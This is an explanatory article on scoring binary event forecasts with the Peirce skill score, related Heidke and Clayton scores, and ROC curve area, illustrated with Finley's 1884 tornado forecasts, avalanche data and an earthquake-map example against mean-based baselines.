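# Comparing binary event forecasts with the Peirce skill score and ROC area, and judging when one beats a mean-based baseline

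## Binary events, forecasts and baselines

A binary event either happens or does not in a stated place and period, such as a tornado in one district between seven in the morning and three in the afternoon, an earthquake above a stated magnitude in one square of a map within ten years, or a recession in a given quarter. Some forecasters of such events issue a yes or no, while others issue a number, such as a probability or a rank, which the user turns into a yes or no. Forecast verification compares these forecasts with what happened. It developed in meteorology, and its tools are now also used in seismology, medicine and economics.

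The Peirce skill score is the share of events that the forecaster caught, minus the share of non-events for which the forecaster raised an alarm. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the same two shares against each other as the forecaster lowers the threshold for raising an alarm, and the area under it summarises how well the forecast ranks events above non-events. Neither the score nor the area means much without a baseline, because many rare events recur in the same places, and a person who knows only the long-run averages can often say where the next ones are likely. An elaborate forecast is worth the extra effort only if it does better than a forecast based on those averages.

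### Finley's tornado forecasts

The standard teaching example, also one of the oldest, is the set of tornado forecasts that Sergeant John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued in the spring of 1884. Twice a day, he called conditions in each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States "favorable" or "unfavorable" for tornadoes. Murphy (1996) reconstructs the procedure in *The Finley Affair*. Most forecasts covered eight hours, but some for May covered sixteen. A forecast of tornadoes counted as correct only if at least one funnel-shaped cloud passed clearly within the district during the period.

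From March to May, Finley made 2,803 forecasts. He forecast tornadoes 100 times and was right 28 times (hits) and wrong 72 times (false alarms). Of the 2,703 times he forecast none, tornadoes occurred 23 times (misses) and did not occur 2,680 times (correct negatives). He reported his results as percentages of correct forecasts. For the whole season that percentage, the accuracy, is (28 + 2,680)/2,803, or 96.6%.

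In *Science* that August, weeks later, a correspondent who signed as "G." objected that an "ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still be right about 95% of the time. In September the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert made the same point using Finley's own figures. A forecaster who said "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right on 2,752 of them, or 98.2%. Gilbert thought the forecasts themselves encouraging. The fallacy, according to the passage that Halbert (2021) reprints in *Library Series*, was to count successes with rare and common events as if they were equally hard.

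The 1.6-point difference comes from Finley's 100 alarms. If he had replaced them all with "no tornado", he would have lost 28 correct forecasts and gained 72. Alarms raise accuracy only when more than half of them are right, which is hard to achieve when events are rare. Finley achieved it once, in his eight-hour forecasts for May, when 8 of 10 alarms were right. His accuracy was 98.6%, compared with 97.5% for a constant "no".

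This is now called the accuracy paradox. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, criticize accuracy because it gives high scores to forecasts with no skill and gives forecasters a reason never to warn. The second problem is more serious when the event is dangerous, because a missed tornado usually does far more harm than a needless warning.

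### The two-by-two table

Finley printed no table of the four counts, but all the early replies to him depend on them. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, places those replies 15 to 20 years ahead of the work by Francis Galton and Karl Pearson that usually gets the credit for founding the analysis of such tables. With the letters that most later authors use, the table looks like this:

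| | Event occurred | No event occurred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event forecast | a = 28 (hits) | b = 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| No event forecast | c = 23 (misses) | d = 2,680 (correct negatives) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | n = 2,803 |

Three ratios from the table recur throughout the subject.

- The base rate, s = (a + c)/n, is the share of all cases in which the event happens. Meteorologists also call it the climatological probability. For Finley's tornadoes it is 51/2,803, or 1.8%.
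- The hit rate, H = a/(a + c), is the share of events that the forecaster announced: 28/51, or 0.549.
- The false alarm rate, F = b/(b + d), is the share of non-events for which the forecaster announced an event: 72/2,752, or 0.026.

F is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that turn out false, b/(a + b), which many authors call the false alarm *ratio*. Finley issued alarms on 2.6% of the quiet occasions, yet 72% of his alarms were false. Both figures count the same 72 false alarms, but F divides them by the number of quiet occasions and the ratio divides them by the number of alarms. *Corrigendum* (2009), a correction notice in *Weather and Forecasting*, reports a survey of 26 articles that used these terms in American Meteorological Society journals between 2001 and 2007. Ten of them used the terms inconsistently with the accepted definitions. The notice advises authors to state how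 they calculate each figure.

The share of alarms that prove right depends on the base rate s as well as on H and F. It equals sH/(sH + (1 − s)F), which is 28% for Finley's forecasts. If tornadoes had been ten times as common and H and F had stayed the same, 82% of his alarms would have been right, even though he would have been no better at telling dangerous afternoons from safe ones.

All these figures also depend on what counts as a case. When G. E. Curtis first scored Finley's forecasts for June 1885 district by district, hits made up 21% of the cases in which a tornado was forecast or observed. Murphy reports that this rose to 40% when Curtis let adjacent districts count. Finley himself considered his 800 or so reporting stations too few for the territory. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, thinks this sparse network is the most likely reason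 Finley forecast nearly twice as many tornadoes as observers reported. Some of the 72 false alarms may therefore have been real tornadoes that nobody saw.

### From a probability to an alarm

Finley's forecasts were yes-or-no. Modern forecasts more often give a probability for each case, and the user chooses a threshold and raises an alarm wherever the probability exceeds it. Rankings can be used the same way. A map that ranks squares by their number of past earthquakes contains no probabilities, but a user can still put the top 5% of squares under alarm. Lowering the threshold can only add alarms, so neither H nor F can fall. A single probability forecast therefore yields a two-by-two table for each threshold, and the ROC curve plots H against F across these tables.

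The best threshold depends on the losses from each kind of error. Suppose a miss causes a loss M, a false alarm causes a loss A, and acting on a correct alarm causes none. If the event has probability p, the expected loss is (1 − p)A from issuing an alarm and pM from not issuing one. Issuing an alarm therefore gives the smaller expected loss when p is greater than A/(A + M). A user who loses 19 times as much from a miss as from a false alarm should act on any probability above 5%. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) express the same rule as a ratio in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*. A threshold θ suits a user whose loss from a false alarm, divided by the loss from a miss, equals θ/(1 − θ). Nichols had already argued in 1890 that the more serious the event, the smaller the probability that justifies a warning.

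The rule also explains why accuracy was misleading. As Dimitriadis and colleagues note, the share of wrong forecasts is the special case in which θ is one half, which means a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. Hardly anyone in the path of a tornado would weigh them equally. On Finley's counts, heeding his alarms was better than ignoring them for anyone who considered a miss more than 72/28, or about 2.6, times as bad as a false alarm.

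### Discrimination and calibration

A probability forecast can be good in two separate ways. In an example with ten districts, two will have a tornado. One forecaster gives a 90% chance of a tornado to those two districts and 80% to the other eight. A second forecaster gives 20% to all ten.

The second forecaster's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, because tornadoes struck exactly 20% of the districts with a forecast of 20%. The first forecaster's are badly calibrated, since eight districts had a forecast of 80% and none had a tornado. But the first forecaster ranked the two districts that had tornadoes above all the others, so a threshold of 85% raises the alarm in those two only, giving H = 1 and F = 0. No threshold makes the second forecast useful, because the alarm goes up either everywhere or nowhere. The second forecast therefore has no discrimination, which is the ability to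 rank events above non-events.

The second forecaster's fault is more serious. If the first forecaster's habits are stable, a user can learn from past cases to read "90%" as near certainty and "80%" as near safety. Relabelling cannot fix the second forecast, because it does not separate events from non-events. As Dimitriadis and colleagues point out, the ROC curve stays the same under any relabelling that preserves the order of the forecasts, so the area under it measures only discrimination. A forecast can therefore have a perfect ROC area and still mislead everyone who takes its probabilities at face value. In the example, a user with a threshold of 50% would take shelter ten times on the first forecaster's advice, eight of them unnecessarily.

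The two faults can occur separately in real forecasts. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared four sets of day-ahead solar flare probabilities from 2016 and 2017. The Belgian and Irish forecasts gave probabilities that were too high, while the Korean forecast was the weakest at telling flare days from quiet ones. The American forecast did well in both respects.

### Skill and its references

Skill, in the technical sense, is improvement over a stated reference forecast. The usual formula, as the meteorologists' reference website *Forecast verification* gives it, is

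skill = (score of forecast − score of reference) / (score of perfect forecast − score of reference),

so that 1 is perfection, 0 is no improvement and a negative value means that the reference did better. The word "stated" carries a lot of weight. Put Finley's accuracy into the formula with the constant "no tornado" as the reference, and his skill is (2,708 − 2,752)/(2,803 − 2,752), or −0.86. Now let the reference be a forecaster who raises 100 alarms at random. That forecaster would on average get about 2,656 forecasts right, and Finley's skill becomes +0.36. The forecasts and the measure are the same in both sums.

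Random alarms are the most lenient of the usual references. The random forecaster issues as many alarms as the real one but places them at random, so the expected proportion that are hits equals the base rate. For 100 alarms, the expected number of hits is 100 × 51/2,803, or 1.8. Finley had 28, about fifteen times as many, which is why Ebert and Milne consider his forecasts skilful even though the ignoramus was more accurate. *Forecast verification* cautions that chance is usually not the best standard of comparison in meteorology.

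A second reference is a constant rate for every case, such as a 1.8% probability of a tornado in every district on every occasion. If that rate is the event's frequency in the test period, it is the best possible constant forecast, but it can be known only in hindsight. In 1889 H. H. Clayton, a meteorologist at the Blue Hill Observatory in Massachusetts, objected to using the test-period frequency and wanted frequencies from an earlier period instead. Murphy agrees with him, because forecasters compared with a hindsight reference get no credit for recognising that the season would be unusual.

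Place-by-place averages are harder to beat than constant-rate forecasts, sometimes much harder. They give each district its own past frequency, and a fuller version would do so for each month as well. A forecaster who knows only which districts get the most tornadoes will easily outdo random alarms across all 18, even without being able to tell one day from another in any of them. Clayton's reasoning applies fully here: people ought to know the climate where they live, so a forecast has value only as far as it exceeds what they could get by "stating well known, or easily ascertained climatic facts". Place-by-place averages and constant-rate forecasts are both mean-based baselines, because they use past averages and nothing about the present situation.

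The last common reference is persistence, the forecast that whatever is happening now will continue. For tornadoes this means forecasting "no" nearly all the time, but persistence is a strong baseline for recessions because they last for months.

Nobody seems to have settled how Finley's forecasts would compare with the harder baseline, tornado climatology. Halbert looked for figures on how well climatology alone would score and found none. He guesses that Finley did about as well as climatology or slightly worse, because Finley had compiled tornado climatologies himself and used them in forecasting. Forecasts "fifteen times better than chance" may therefore have been no better than climatology.

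A claim that a forecast is better needs to specify which baseline it beats, by what measure, and on how much evidence. The amount of evidence is easy to overlook when the total number of forecasts is large. Finley made 2,803 forecasts, but his hit rate rests on only 51 tornadoes, so one hit more or fewer would have changed it by about two percentage points. Adding more cases without tornadoes would not have made the hit rate more precise.

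## Computing the Peirce skill score

In the letters of the two-by-two table, the formula for the Peirce skill score (PSS) is

PSS = H − F = a/(a + c) − b/(b + d) = (ad − bc)/((a + c)(b + d)).

Finley's hit rate of 0.549 and false alarm rate of 0.026 give him a score of 0.523. Scores range from −1, for a forecaster who is wrong every time, to 1, for one who catches every event with no false alarms. Anyone with a negative score could make it positive by swapping every "yes" and "no". The score also doesn't depend on which outcome counts as the event, as Stephenson points out. If Finley had treated "no tornado" as the event, H would have become 1 − F and F would have become 1 − H, leaving the difference between them unchanged.

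Because the two rates have different denominators, a miss and a false alarm lower the score by very different amounts. Turning one miss into a hit would have raised Finley's score by 1/51, or about 0.02, while avoiding one false alarm would have raised it by only 1/2,752. He would have had to avoid 54 false alarms to gain as much as from one more hit. In general, the number of false alarms equivalent to one hit is (1 − s)/s, where s is the base rate. Much of the argument about the score is over whether this ratio is sensible.

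Stephenson gives an approximate standard error for large samples:

standard error = √(H(1 − H)/n₁ + F(1 − F)/n₀),

where n₁ is the number of events and n₀ the number of non-events. For Finley this is √(0.00486 + 0.00001), or about 0.07, which puts a 95% interval at roughly 0.39 to 0.66. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 51 tornadoes. The formula assumes that the cases are independent, and Finley's probably were not, since one storm system can produce tornadoes in neighbouring districts on the same afternoon. The true uncertainty is then larger than 0.07. The formula also assumes that the forecaster fixed the alarm threshold in advance. Someone who tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the highest score on the same cases will get a flattering score and an interval that is too narrow.

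### Peirce's imaginary forecaster

The American logician and philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed the score in November 1884, four months after Finley's article, in a letter to *Science* titled *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. He derived it with a thought experiment. He first assumed that two forecasting methods are equally good if they produce the same four counts in the long run, so he could replace the real forecaster with an imaginary one whose forecasts give the same table.

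The imaginary forecaster takes a share i of the questions to an "infallible witness" and the rest to an "utterly ignorant person", who says "yes" a share j of the time whatever the weather. Beh sets out Peirce's four equations, one for each cell of the table. Dividing the two for "yes" forecasts by the numbers of events and non-events gives

H = i + (1 − i)j,

F = (1 − i)j.

Before an event, the infallible witness always says "yes" and the ignorant one says it with frequency j, so H = i + (1 − i)j. On a quiet occasion, only the ignorant witness ever says "yes", so F = (1 − i)j. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives i = H − F, which Peirce called the measure of "the science of the method". For Finley's forecasts, i is 0.523 and j is 0.055. His table is what we would expect from someone who consulted an oracle on 52% of occasions and on the others said "tornado" at random about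 one time in eighteen.

The story helps interpret the number but does not describe how Finley worked. He presumably knew a little about every afternoon, whereas the imaginary forecaster knows everything about half of them and nothing about the rest.

In the same letter, Peirce also measured a method's usefulness by its average profit per prediction. Murphy thinks this was quite possibly the first mathematical treatment of what weather forecasts are worth in money. In a simple version, where each hit brings a profit P and each false alarm costs L, the average profit is (aP − bL)/n. This measure and the PSS can rank methods differently. Suppose a rival of Finley's had caught 40 of the 51 tornadoes but raised 272 false alarms. The rival's PSS would be 0.69, well above Finley's. But if P were five times L, Finley's forecasts would make a profit and the rival's a loss.

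Others later rediscovered the score, mostly without knowing about Peirce. W. J. Youden published it in 1950 as an index for medical tests, J = sensitivity + specificity − 1, where sensitivity is H and specificity is 1 − F. Baker and Kramer (2007) treat the two men's work together in *Peirce, Youden, and Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves*. In the Netherlands, Kuipers introduced a similar index in 1954, which became widely known through a 1965 report by Hanssen and Kuipers. Murphy notes that Kuipers originally corrected for chance with historical frequencies, while Peirce used those of the test sample. Flueck renamed the score the "true skill statistic" in 1987. He credited Peirce in a footnote but also stated there that a score by H. H. Clayton was identical, which is true only when the number of alarms equals the number of events.

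Peirce's name is sometimes misspelled as "Pierce". CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, has "Pierce's skill score", and Stephenson's article uses both spellings. Anyone searching for work on the score has to try both, as well as the score's later names.

### Random and constant forecasts

A forecaster who always says "yes" has H = F = 1, and one who always says "no" has H = F = 0, so both score zero. Never forecasting a tornado, which beat Finley's forecasts on accuracy, scores 0 against his 0.523. Random alarms also score zero on average, because they are as likely when no event follows as when one does. For example, saying "yes" at random 10% of the time gives an H and an F both close to 0.1.

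Meteorologists call a score "equitable" if it gives all random and constant forecasts the same value. Stephenson reports a proof by Gandin and Murphy (1992) that, for yes-or-no forecasts, the PSS is the only equitable score that is a weighted sum of the four counts. This means that forecasters cannot raise their expected score by hedging towards the more common outcome. In Stephenson's example, Finley withdraws about half of his alarms at random, so that he forecasts tornadoes only as often as observers reported them. His accuracy would rise from 96.6% to 97.4% with no new information about tornadoes. His PSS would fall by half, to 0.261, because withdrawing any share of the alarms at random reduces H, F and the difference between them by that same share.

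A score above zero shows only that a forecast beats random alarms and constant answers. Forecasts based on each place's average can score well above zero. If nine of Finley's 18 districts had nine-tenths of the tornadoes, a forecaster who always predicted tornadoes in those nine and never in the others would have an H of 0.9 and an F of about 0.5. The PSS would be about 0.4, even if the forecaster knew nothing about the weather on any particular day.

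### When an alarm raises the score

Suppose a forecaster has a calibrated probability p for each case and wants the highest expected PSS. There are n cases, of which about ns will be events. Changing one forecast from "no" to "yes" has two possible effects:

- With probability p the event happens, and the new alarm adds 1/(ns) to H.
- With probability 1 − p it does not, and the new alarm adds 1/(n(1 − s)) to F.

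The expected change in the score is therefore

(1/n) × [p/s − (1 − p)/(1 − s)] = (p − s)/(n s(1 − s)).

This is positive when p is greater than s, so the best policy is to raise an alarm whenever the event is more likely than its base rate. For Finley's tornadoes, a probability of 2% would have been enough to justify an alarm.

The rule dates back to work by Mason in 1979. Pujol, Baggio and colleagues (2025) illustrate it with real data in *Improving prediction of heavy rainfall in the Mediterranean with Neural Networks*. They trained networks to forecast whether rainfall at French weather stations would exceed a high limit. For the wettest 5% of three-hour periods, a network trained with the standard objective, which favours calibrated probabilities, got its highest PSS at a probability threshold of 0.05. The score dropped quickly at higher thresholds, and at 0.5, which many people would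 choose by default, the network missed most of the heavy rain.

When Pujol and colleagues gave the rare events extra weight in training, the best threshold moved to about 0.5. In theory, the extra weight turns a true probability q into q(1 − s)/(q(1 − s) + s(1 − q)), which equals 0.5 exactly when q equals s. A threshold of 0.5 on the weighted forecasts should therefore raise alarms on the same occasions as a threshold of s on the unweighted ones.

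With the threshold set at the base rate, the best network scored close to 0.8. The raw output of Arome, the French weather service's regional model, scored between about 0.4 and 0.6 on the 5% events, depending on the length of the period. Some of that gap may come from the threshold, since Arome's raw forecasts were not adjusted to suit the PSS. The threshold cannot explain the whole gap, because the network also did better on the Heidke score, a different measure, at a threshold of 0.5.

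The low threshold also explains why a forecaster can have a good PSS and still raise many false alarms. Suppose an event has a base rate of 5% and a forecaster has an H of 0.9 and an F of 0.1. The PSS is an excellent 0.8, yet about two out of three alarms are false, because 10% of the non-events is a much larger number than 90% of the events. Pujol and colleagues accept the extra false alarms because they believe that missing a flood-producing storm harms society far more than a needless warning. That is a reasonable view of floods, but it depends on a judgement about relative harm that the PSS formula does not include.

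### The Heidke and Clayton scores

Two other scores have the same ad − bc on top and divide it by something else. The Heidke score is the usual name for skill in accuracy over random alarms, which came to 0.36 for Finley. In terms of the four counts,

Heidke = 2(ad − bc)/((a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)).

To three decimal places, Finley's score is 0.355. (Stephenson prints 0.365, apparently by mistake.) It is easiest to read as a reduction in errors. Finley made 95 errors, while 100 random alarms would have led to about 147, so he made 35.5% fewer. M. H. Doolittle, a mathematician in the debate over Finley's forecasts, worked out the formula in 1888, almost 40 years before Heidke, but did not claim "any scientific value" for it. He thought that averaging successes with tornadoes and successes with quiet weather was worthless, and that correcting the average for chance only made this harder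 to see.

The Clayton score starts from the forecasts. It is the share of alarms that prove right, minus the share of "no" forecasts that an event follows:

Clayton = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d) = (ad − bc)/((a + b)(c + d)).

The Clayton score for Finley's forecasts is 0.280 − 0.009, or 0.271. Swapping the rows and columns of the table when computing the PSS gives the Clayton score instead.

Ebert and Milne compare the three scores on two invented forecasts, A and B. Both have 5 hits, 500 correct negatives and 6 errors, but five of A's errors are false alarms and five of B's are misses. A's table has 6 events and B's has 10, so A and B could not be competing forecasts for one season. A forecast C that competed with B would cover the same 10 events and 501 non-events. Suppose C also has 6 errors, made up of one miss and five false alarms.

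| | Finley | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 28 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| False alarms | 72 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Misses | 23 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Correct negatives | 2,680 | 500 | 500 | 496 |
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Peirce | 0.523 | 0.823 | 0.498 | 0.890 |
| Heidke | 0.355 | 0.619 | 0.619 | 0.744 |
| Clayton | 0.271 | 0.498 | 0.823 | 0.641 |

A has a higher PSS than B, B has a higher Clayton score than A by exactly the same margin, and their Heidke scores are equal. Unlike A and B, forecasts B and C cover the same events. C has fewer misses than B and scores higher on both the PSS and the Heidke score, but B has the higher Clayton score.

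### Three requirements for a skill score

Ebert and Milne argue that the PSS is the only score in the literature fit for judging yes-or-no forecasts of rare and severe events. They base this on three requirements.

A skill score should discount the successes that random alarms would have had. Accuracy doesn't do this, and neither does the F1 score, 2a/(2a + b + c), which is popular in machine learning. Finley's F1 is 0.37, and the same number of random alarms would get 0.02. F1 exceeds its random value whenever a forecast beats chance, but that value changes from one table to the next, so the reader has to work it out every time. For the Peirce, Heidke and Clayton scores, the random value is always zero. Few people would dispute this requirement, but it doesn't single out one score.

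The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's idea of direction of fit concerns which of two things has to match the other. In her example, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the man's list, he has bought the wrong thing, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the list is wrong. Forecasters are in the detective's position because their forecasts have to match the world. Ebert and Milne conclude that the number of events must stay fixed when one imagines a perfect performance. They reject the excuse that a forecaster would have had a higher skill score if more tornadoes had occurred.

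The PSS meets this requirement. Finley made about 52.4 more correct forecasts than expected by chance. A perfect forecaster would have issued 51 alarms for the same 51 tornadoes and beaten chance by 100.1 correct forecasts. Dividing 52.4 by 100.1 gives a PSS of 0.523. The Heidke score instead divides 52.4 by 147.4, which is the number of correct forecasts a perfect forecaster would make minus the number expected by chance from someone who issues 100 alarms. Ebert and Milne call the Heidke score incoherent because a perfect forecaster would not issue 100 alarms for 51 tornadoes.

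In the Clayton score, the alarms are fixed and the weather is adjusted to match them. Doolittle had already recognized this in 1885. Peirce derived his own score by imagining a witness who knew the future. If he had instead imagined a djinn who made some of the predictions come true, the same reasoning would have led him to the Clayton formula.

This argument is good on what forecasters are trying to do, but weaker on what their readers need to know. Someone who has just heard a tornado warning wants to know how often such warnings come true. That share, a/(a + b), is in the Clayton score but not in the PSS. Doolittle complained at the time that Peirce's method "attaches very little importance to the proportion of predictions fulfilled". The charge of incoherence also depends on reading the Heidke score as a share of a perfect performance. Ebert and Milne say they have no objection to it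 as a plain reduction in errors.

Missing a severe event is usually worse than raising a false alarm, so a score should penalise misses more heavily. The PSS does this whenever events are rarer than non-events. Clayton's score penalises false alarms more heavily when alarms are rare. Ebert and Milne classify the Heidke score as unweighted because swapping the error counts b and c leaves it unchanged.

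But swapping b and c also changes the number of events, which the direction-of-fit requirement forbids. With the number of events held fixed, the Heidke score does penalise an extra miss more than an extra false alarm. Ebert and Milne prove this in an appendix and say the score gives "the right incentive". The Peirce and Heidke scores therefore differ only in degree on this point.

A bigger problem with this requirement is that the weight the PSS gives to a miss depends on the base rate, not on how much harm the event does. A miss counts 54 times as much as a false alarm for Finley because tornadoes occurred in 1.8% of his cases. Districts half the size would have lowered the base rate and raised the weight, though the tornadoes would have been no more dangerous. For a severe event that happens in 80% of cases, a false alarm would count four times as much as a miss. Ebert and Milne acknowledge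 that the weighting becomes a liability when severe events are common. It seems fairer to say that the weighting happens to penalize the right error more heavily for rare disasters than to say that it is correct.

Even when all three requirements are reasonable, a single score cannot capture everything in the table. For a given number of cases, a two-by-two table has three independent quantities, such as H, F and s, so forecasts with quite different faults can get the same score. Stephenson objects that the PSS hardly depends on b when d is very large. If Finley had raised twice as many false alarms, his PSS would have fallen only from 0.523 to 0.497, while the share of his alarms that were right would have fallen from 28% to 16%.

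The PSS is best reported alongside H, F and s, because a reader can recover the other measures from those three figures together but not from a score of 0.523 alone. In 1893 the climatologist Wladimir Köppen called Gilbert's and Peirce's measures ingenious but one-sided, and thought that putting a single figure on the worth of a prediction was almost as impossible as doing so for a person or a nation. A single figure can be enough, though, if the aim is only to rank two forecasts for a stated purpose.

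### How the score moves the alarm threshold

The choice of score matters in practice because forecasters often use the score to decide when to raise an alarm, and each score has its own best threshold. The best threshold is the base rate, s, for the PSS and 0.5 for accuracy. By the same kind of calculation, a further alarm raises the Heidke score when p is greater than s + (1 − 2s) × Heidke/2, so the threshold depends on how good the forecasts already are. On Finley's figures, the thresholds are 1.8% for the PSS, 19% for Heidke and 50% for accuracy. Pujol and colleagues use 0.5 for the Heidke score with rare events and concede that it may not be the best value. By this calculation, it is best only when the forecasts are close to perfect.

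Ebert and Milne show the effect with avalanche forecasts from a 2004 study by Heierli and colleagues. The method finds the past days whose snow and weather were most like today's and counts how many of them had avalanches. If the count reaches a chosen number k, the forecaster raises the alarm, so a low k means many alarms. The study used one dataset from Switzerland, where the base rate was 7%, and one from Scotland, where it was 20%.

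| Score | Best k, Switzerland | Best k, Scotland |
|---|---|---|
| Peirce | 2 | 3 |
| Heidke | 3 | 5 |

If exactly two of a Swiss day's nearest matches were avalanche days, a forecaster following the PSS would raise the alarm and one following the Heidke score would not. Accuracy kept rising with k and levelled off at 90% or more in the Swiss data. Fewer than a third of the Swiss alarms were right at any k, so accuracy would have been highest with k set so high that no alarm was ever raised.

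When k rose above its best value, the PSS fell steeply in Switzerland but only gently at first in Scotland, because the base rates differ. A missed avalanche counts about 13 times as much as a false alarm at Switzerland's base rate of 7%, and 4 times as much at Scotland's 20%, so each avalanche missed by raising k lowered the Swiss score more.

Ebert and Milne recommend choosing the k with the highest PSS and using accuracy only to break ties. They admit that this leads to more alarms than the Heidke score would, and regard that as an advantage. Whether more alarms are an advantage depends on who acts on them. One of their examples is the Trans-Canada Highway at Rogers Pass, where more than 130 avalanche paths threaten 40 kilometres of road. Leaving the road open on the wrong day can kill people, and closing it needlessly is very expensive. If avalanches were twice as common, the losses from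 each mistake would be the same, but the threshold that maximises the PSS would double.

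## Drawing the ROC curve and measuring its area

A Peirce skill score (PSS) is calculated at one alarm threshold, while the ROC curve plots the hit rate H against the false alarm rate F at every threshold. The Met Office's *Relative operating characteristic (ROC)*, a guide to the British weather service's seasonal forecasts, gives an example of one point on the curve. Someone in North America who prepares for a season among the warmest fifth whenever its forecast probability exceeds 40% would have an H of 0.44 and an F of 0.15. A more cautious person who acted at 20% would have a higher H and a higher F, so their point would be further up and to the right. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011), in *pROC*, trace the method from radar, where it got its name, to psychology and medicine.

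### Building the curve

Drawing the curve requires a forecast value and an outcome for each case. The value can be a probability, a count or any other number meant to be higher where an event is more likely.

1. Sort the cases from the highest forecast value to the lowest.
2. Start with no alarms, at the point F = 0, H = 0.
3. Lower the threshold to the next distinct forecast value, and put all the cases with that value under alarm in one step.
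4. Work out F and H and mark the point.
5. Repeat until every case is under alarm, at F = 1, H = 1.
6. Join the points with straight lines. Between neighbouring points (F₁, H₁) and (F₂, H₂), the area under the line is a trapezoid of size (F₂ − F₁)(H₁ + H₂)/2. The sum of the trapezoids is the area under the curve (AUC).

For example, suppose a map has 1,000 equal cells and 10 of them have an earthquake during the test period, so the base rate is 1%. A mean-based map ranks the cells in three groups by their number of past earthquakes: the 50 most active, the next 150 and the remaining 800. Four of the 10 earthquake cells are in the top 50, and seven are in the top 200.

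| Cells under alarm | Hits | False alarms | H | F | PSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 50 | 4 | 46 | 0.4 | 0.046 | 0.354 |
| Top 200 | 7 | 193 | 0.7 | 0.195 | 0.505 |
| All 1,000 | 10 | 990 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The three trapezoids, from left to right, have areas of 0.009, 0.082 and 0.684, so the AUC is about 0.775. Nearly nine-tenths of that area comes from the last trapezoid, where more than a fifth of the map is under alarm.

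Cells with equal values have to enter in one step because their order within the level is arbitrary. If a program added them one at a time, the AUC would be 0.928 with the earthquake cells first in each level and 0.623 with them last. The straight line for a whole level runs halfway between these two extremes, as *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* points out, and the AUC of 0.775 is their midpoint.

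The points on the straight lines are also achievable on average. A user who wants more alarms than the top 50 cells but fewer than the top 200 can add a random half of the 150 cells in between. On average this catches 1.5 more earthquakes and adds 73.5 false alarms, which gives an H of 0.55 and an F of 0.121, halfway along the line. Pic, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* that any point on a line between two thresholds is the expected result of choosing between them at random in the right proportion.

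Maps also require a decision about whether to count earthquakes or the cells that contain them. Holliday, Rundle and colleagues, in *Space-Time Clustering and Correlations of Major Earthquakes*, count cells but also set the sum of hits and misses equal to the number of earthquakes, which holds only if no two earthquakes share a cell. The difference between the two counts can be large when events cluster. Baddeley, Rubak and colleagues (2025), in *ROC curves for spatial point patterns and presence-absence data*, use a rainforest survey in which 3,604 trees of one species occupy only 1,753 ten-metre squares.

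The other decision is whether to plot F on the horizontal axis or, as some authors do, the share of all cells under alarm. For the top 50 cells, that share is 0.050 and F is 0.046, and the two get closer as events get rarer. Baddeley and colleagues find the share of area easier to interpret. For example, in their data on gold deposits in Western Australia, the tenth of the survey area closest to geological faults contains about half the known deposits.

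### The area as a share of correctly ranked pairs

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen event has a higher forecast value than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting half. This is because each non-event takes up a strip 1/990 wide along the horizontal axis, and the height of the curve over that strip is the share of events with higher forecast values than that non-event. Adding up the areas of the strips therefore averages this share over all non-events.

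The map has 10 × 990 = 9,900 pairs of one earthquake cell and one quiet cell. The earthquake cell is in the higher level in 6,167 pairs and in the lower level in 717, and the other 3,016 pairs are ties. Counting each tie as half, the share of pairs in the right order is (6,167 + 3,016/2)/9,900, or 0.775, the same as the sum of the trapezoid areas.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, brought this interpretation to radiologists. They noted that statisticians already knew the area as the Wilcoxon statistic, which tests whether values in one group tend to exceed those in another. In their example, a reader rated 109 brain scans on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". There were 58 × 51 = 2,958 pairs of one healthy and one diseased patient. The reader rated the diseased patient's scan as more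 abnormal in 2,642 of them, counting each tie as half, which gives an AUC of 0.893.

A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings had an area of 0.911. Hanley and McNeil attribute the gap to the coarse rating scale, because straight lines between a few points run below a smooth curve. The earthquake map has only three levels, so its area of 0.775 is probably too low for the same reason. Its bottom level contains 800 cells and three earthquakes, and even a slightly useful ranking within that level would increase the area. A forecast with many distinct values therefore has an advantage over a coarse one, even if it is no better at separating dangerous places from safe ones at the thresholds people use.

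An AUC of 0.5 corresponds to random ranking and 1 to perfect ranking, but equal steps between them are not equal improvements. Marzban (2004), in *The ROC Curve and the Area under It as Performance Measures*, worked out the area for several idealized forecasts. If the forecast values for events and non-events follow normal distributions with means c₁ and c₀ and standard deviations w₁ and w₀, then

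AUC = Φ((c₁ − c₀)/√(w₀² + w₁²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With both standard deviations equal to 1, moving the means from 0 to 1 apart raises the AUC from 0.5 to 0.76. Moving them from 3 to 4 apart raises it only from 0.983 to 0.998. Marzban concludes that the AUC separates good forecasts from bad ones well but hardly separates good ones from each other.

Verbal labels for the AUC also need care. In *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, Gneiting and Vogel (2018) propose calling values between 0.75 and 0.85 "substantial". The earthquake map's AUC falls in this range, although the map uses only past averages. A "substantial" AUC may therefore reflect only the tendency of events to recur in the same places.

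### The Peirce skill score on the curve

Random alarms have H equal to F on average, so their curve is the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). At any threshold, the vertical distance from the diagonal up to the curve is H − F, which is the PSS. For the top 50 cells, the curve is at 0.4 and the diagonal is at 0.046, a distance of 0.354. The largest distance for this map is 0.505, at the top 200 cells.

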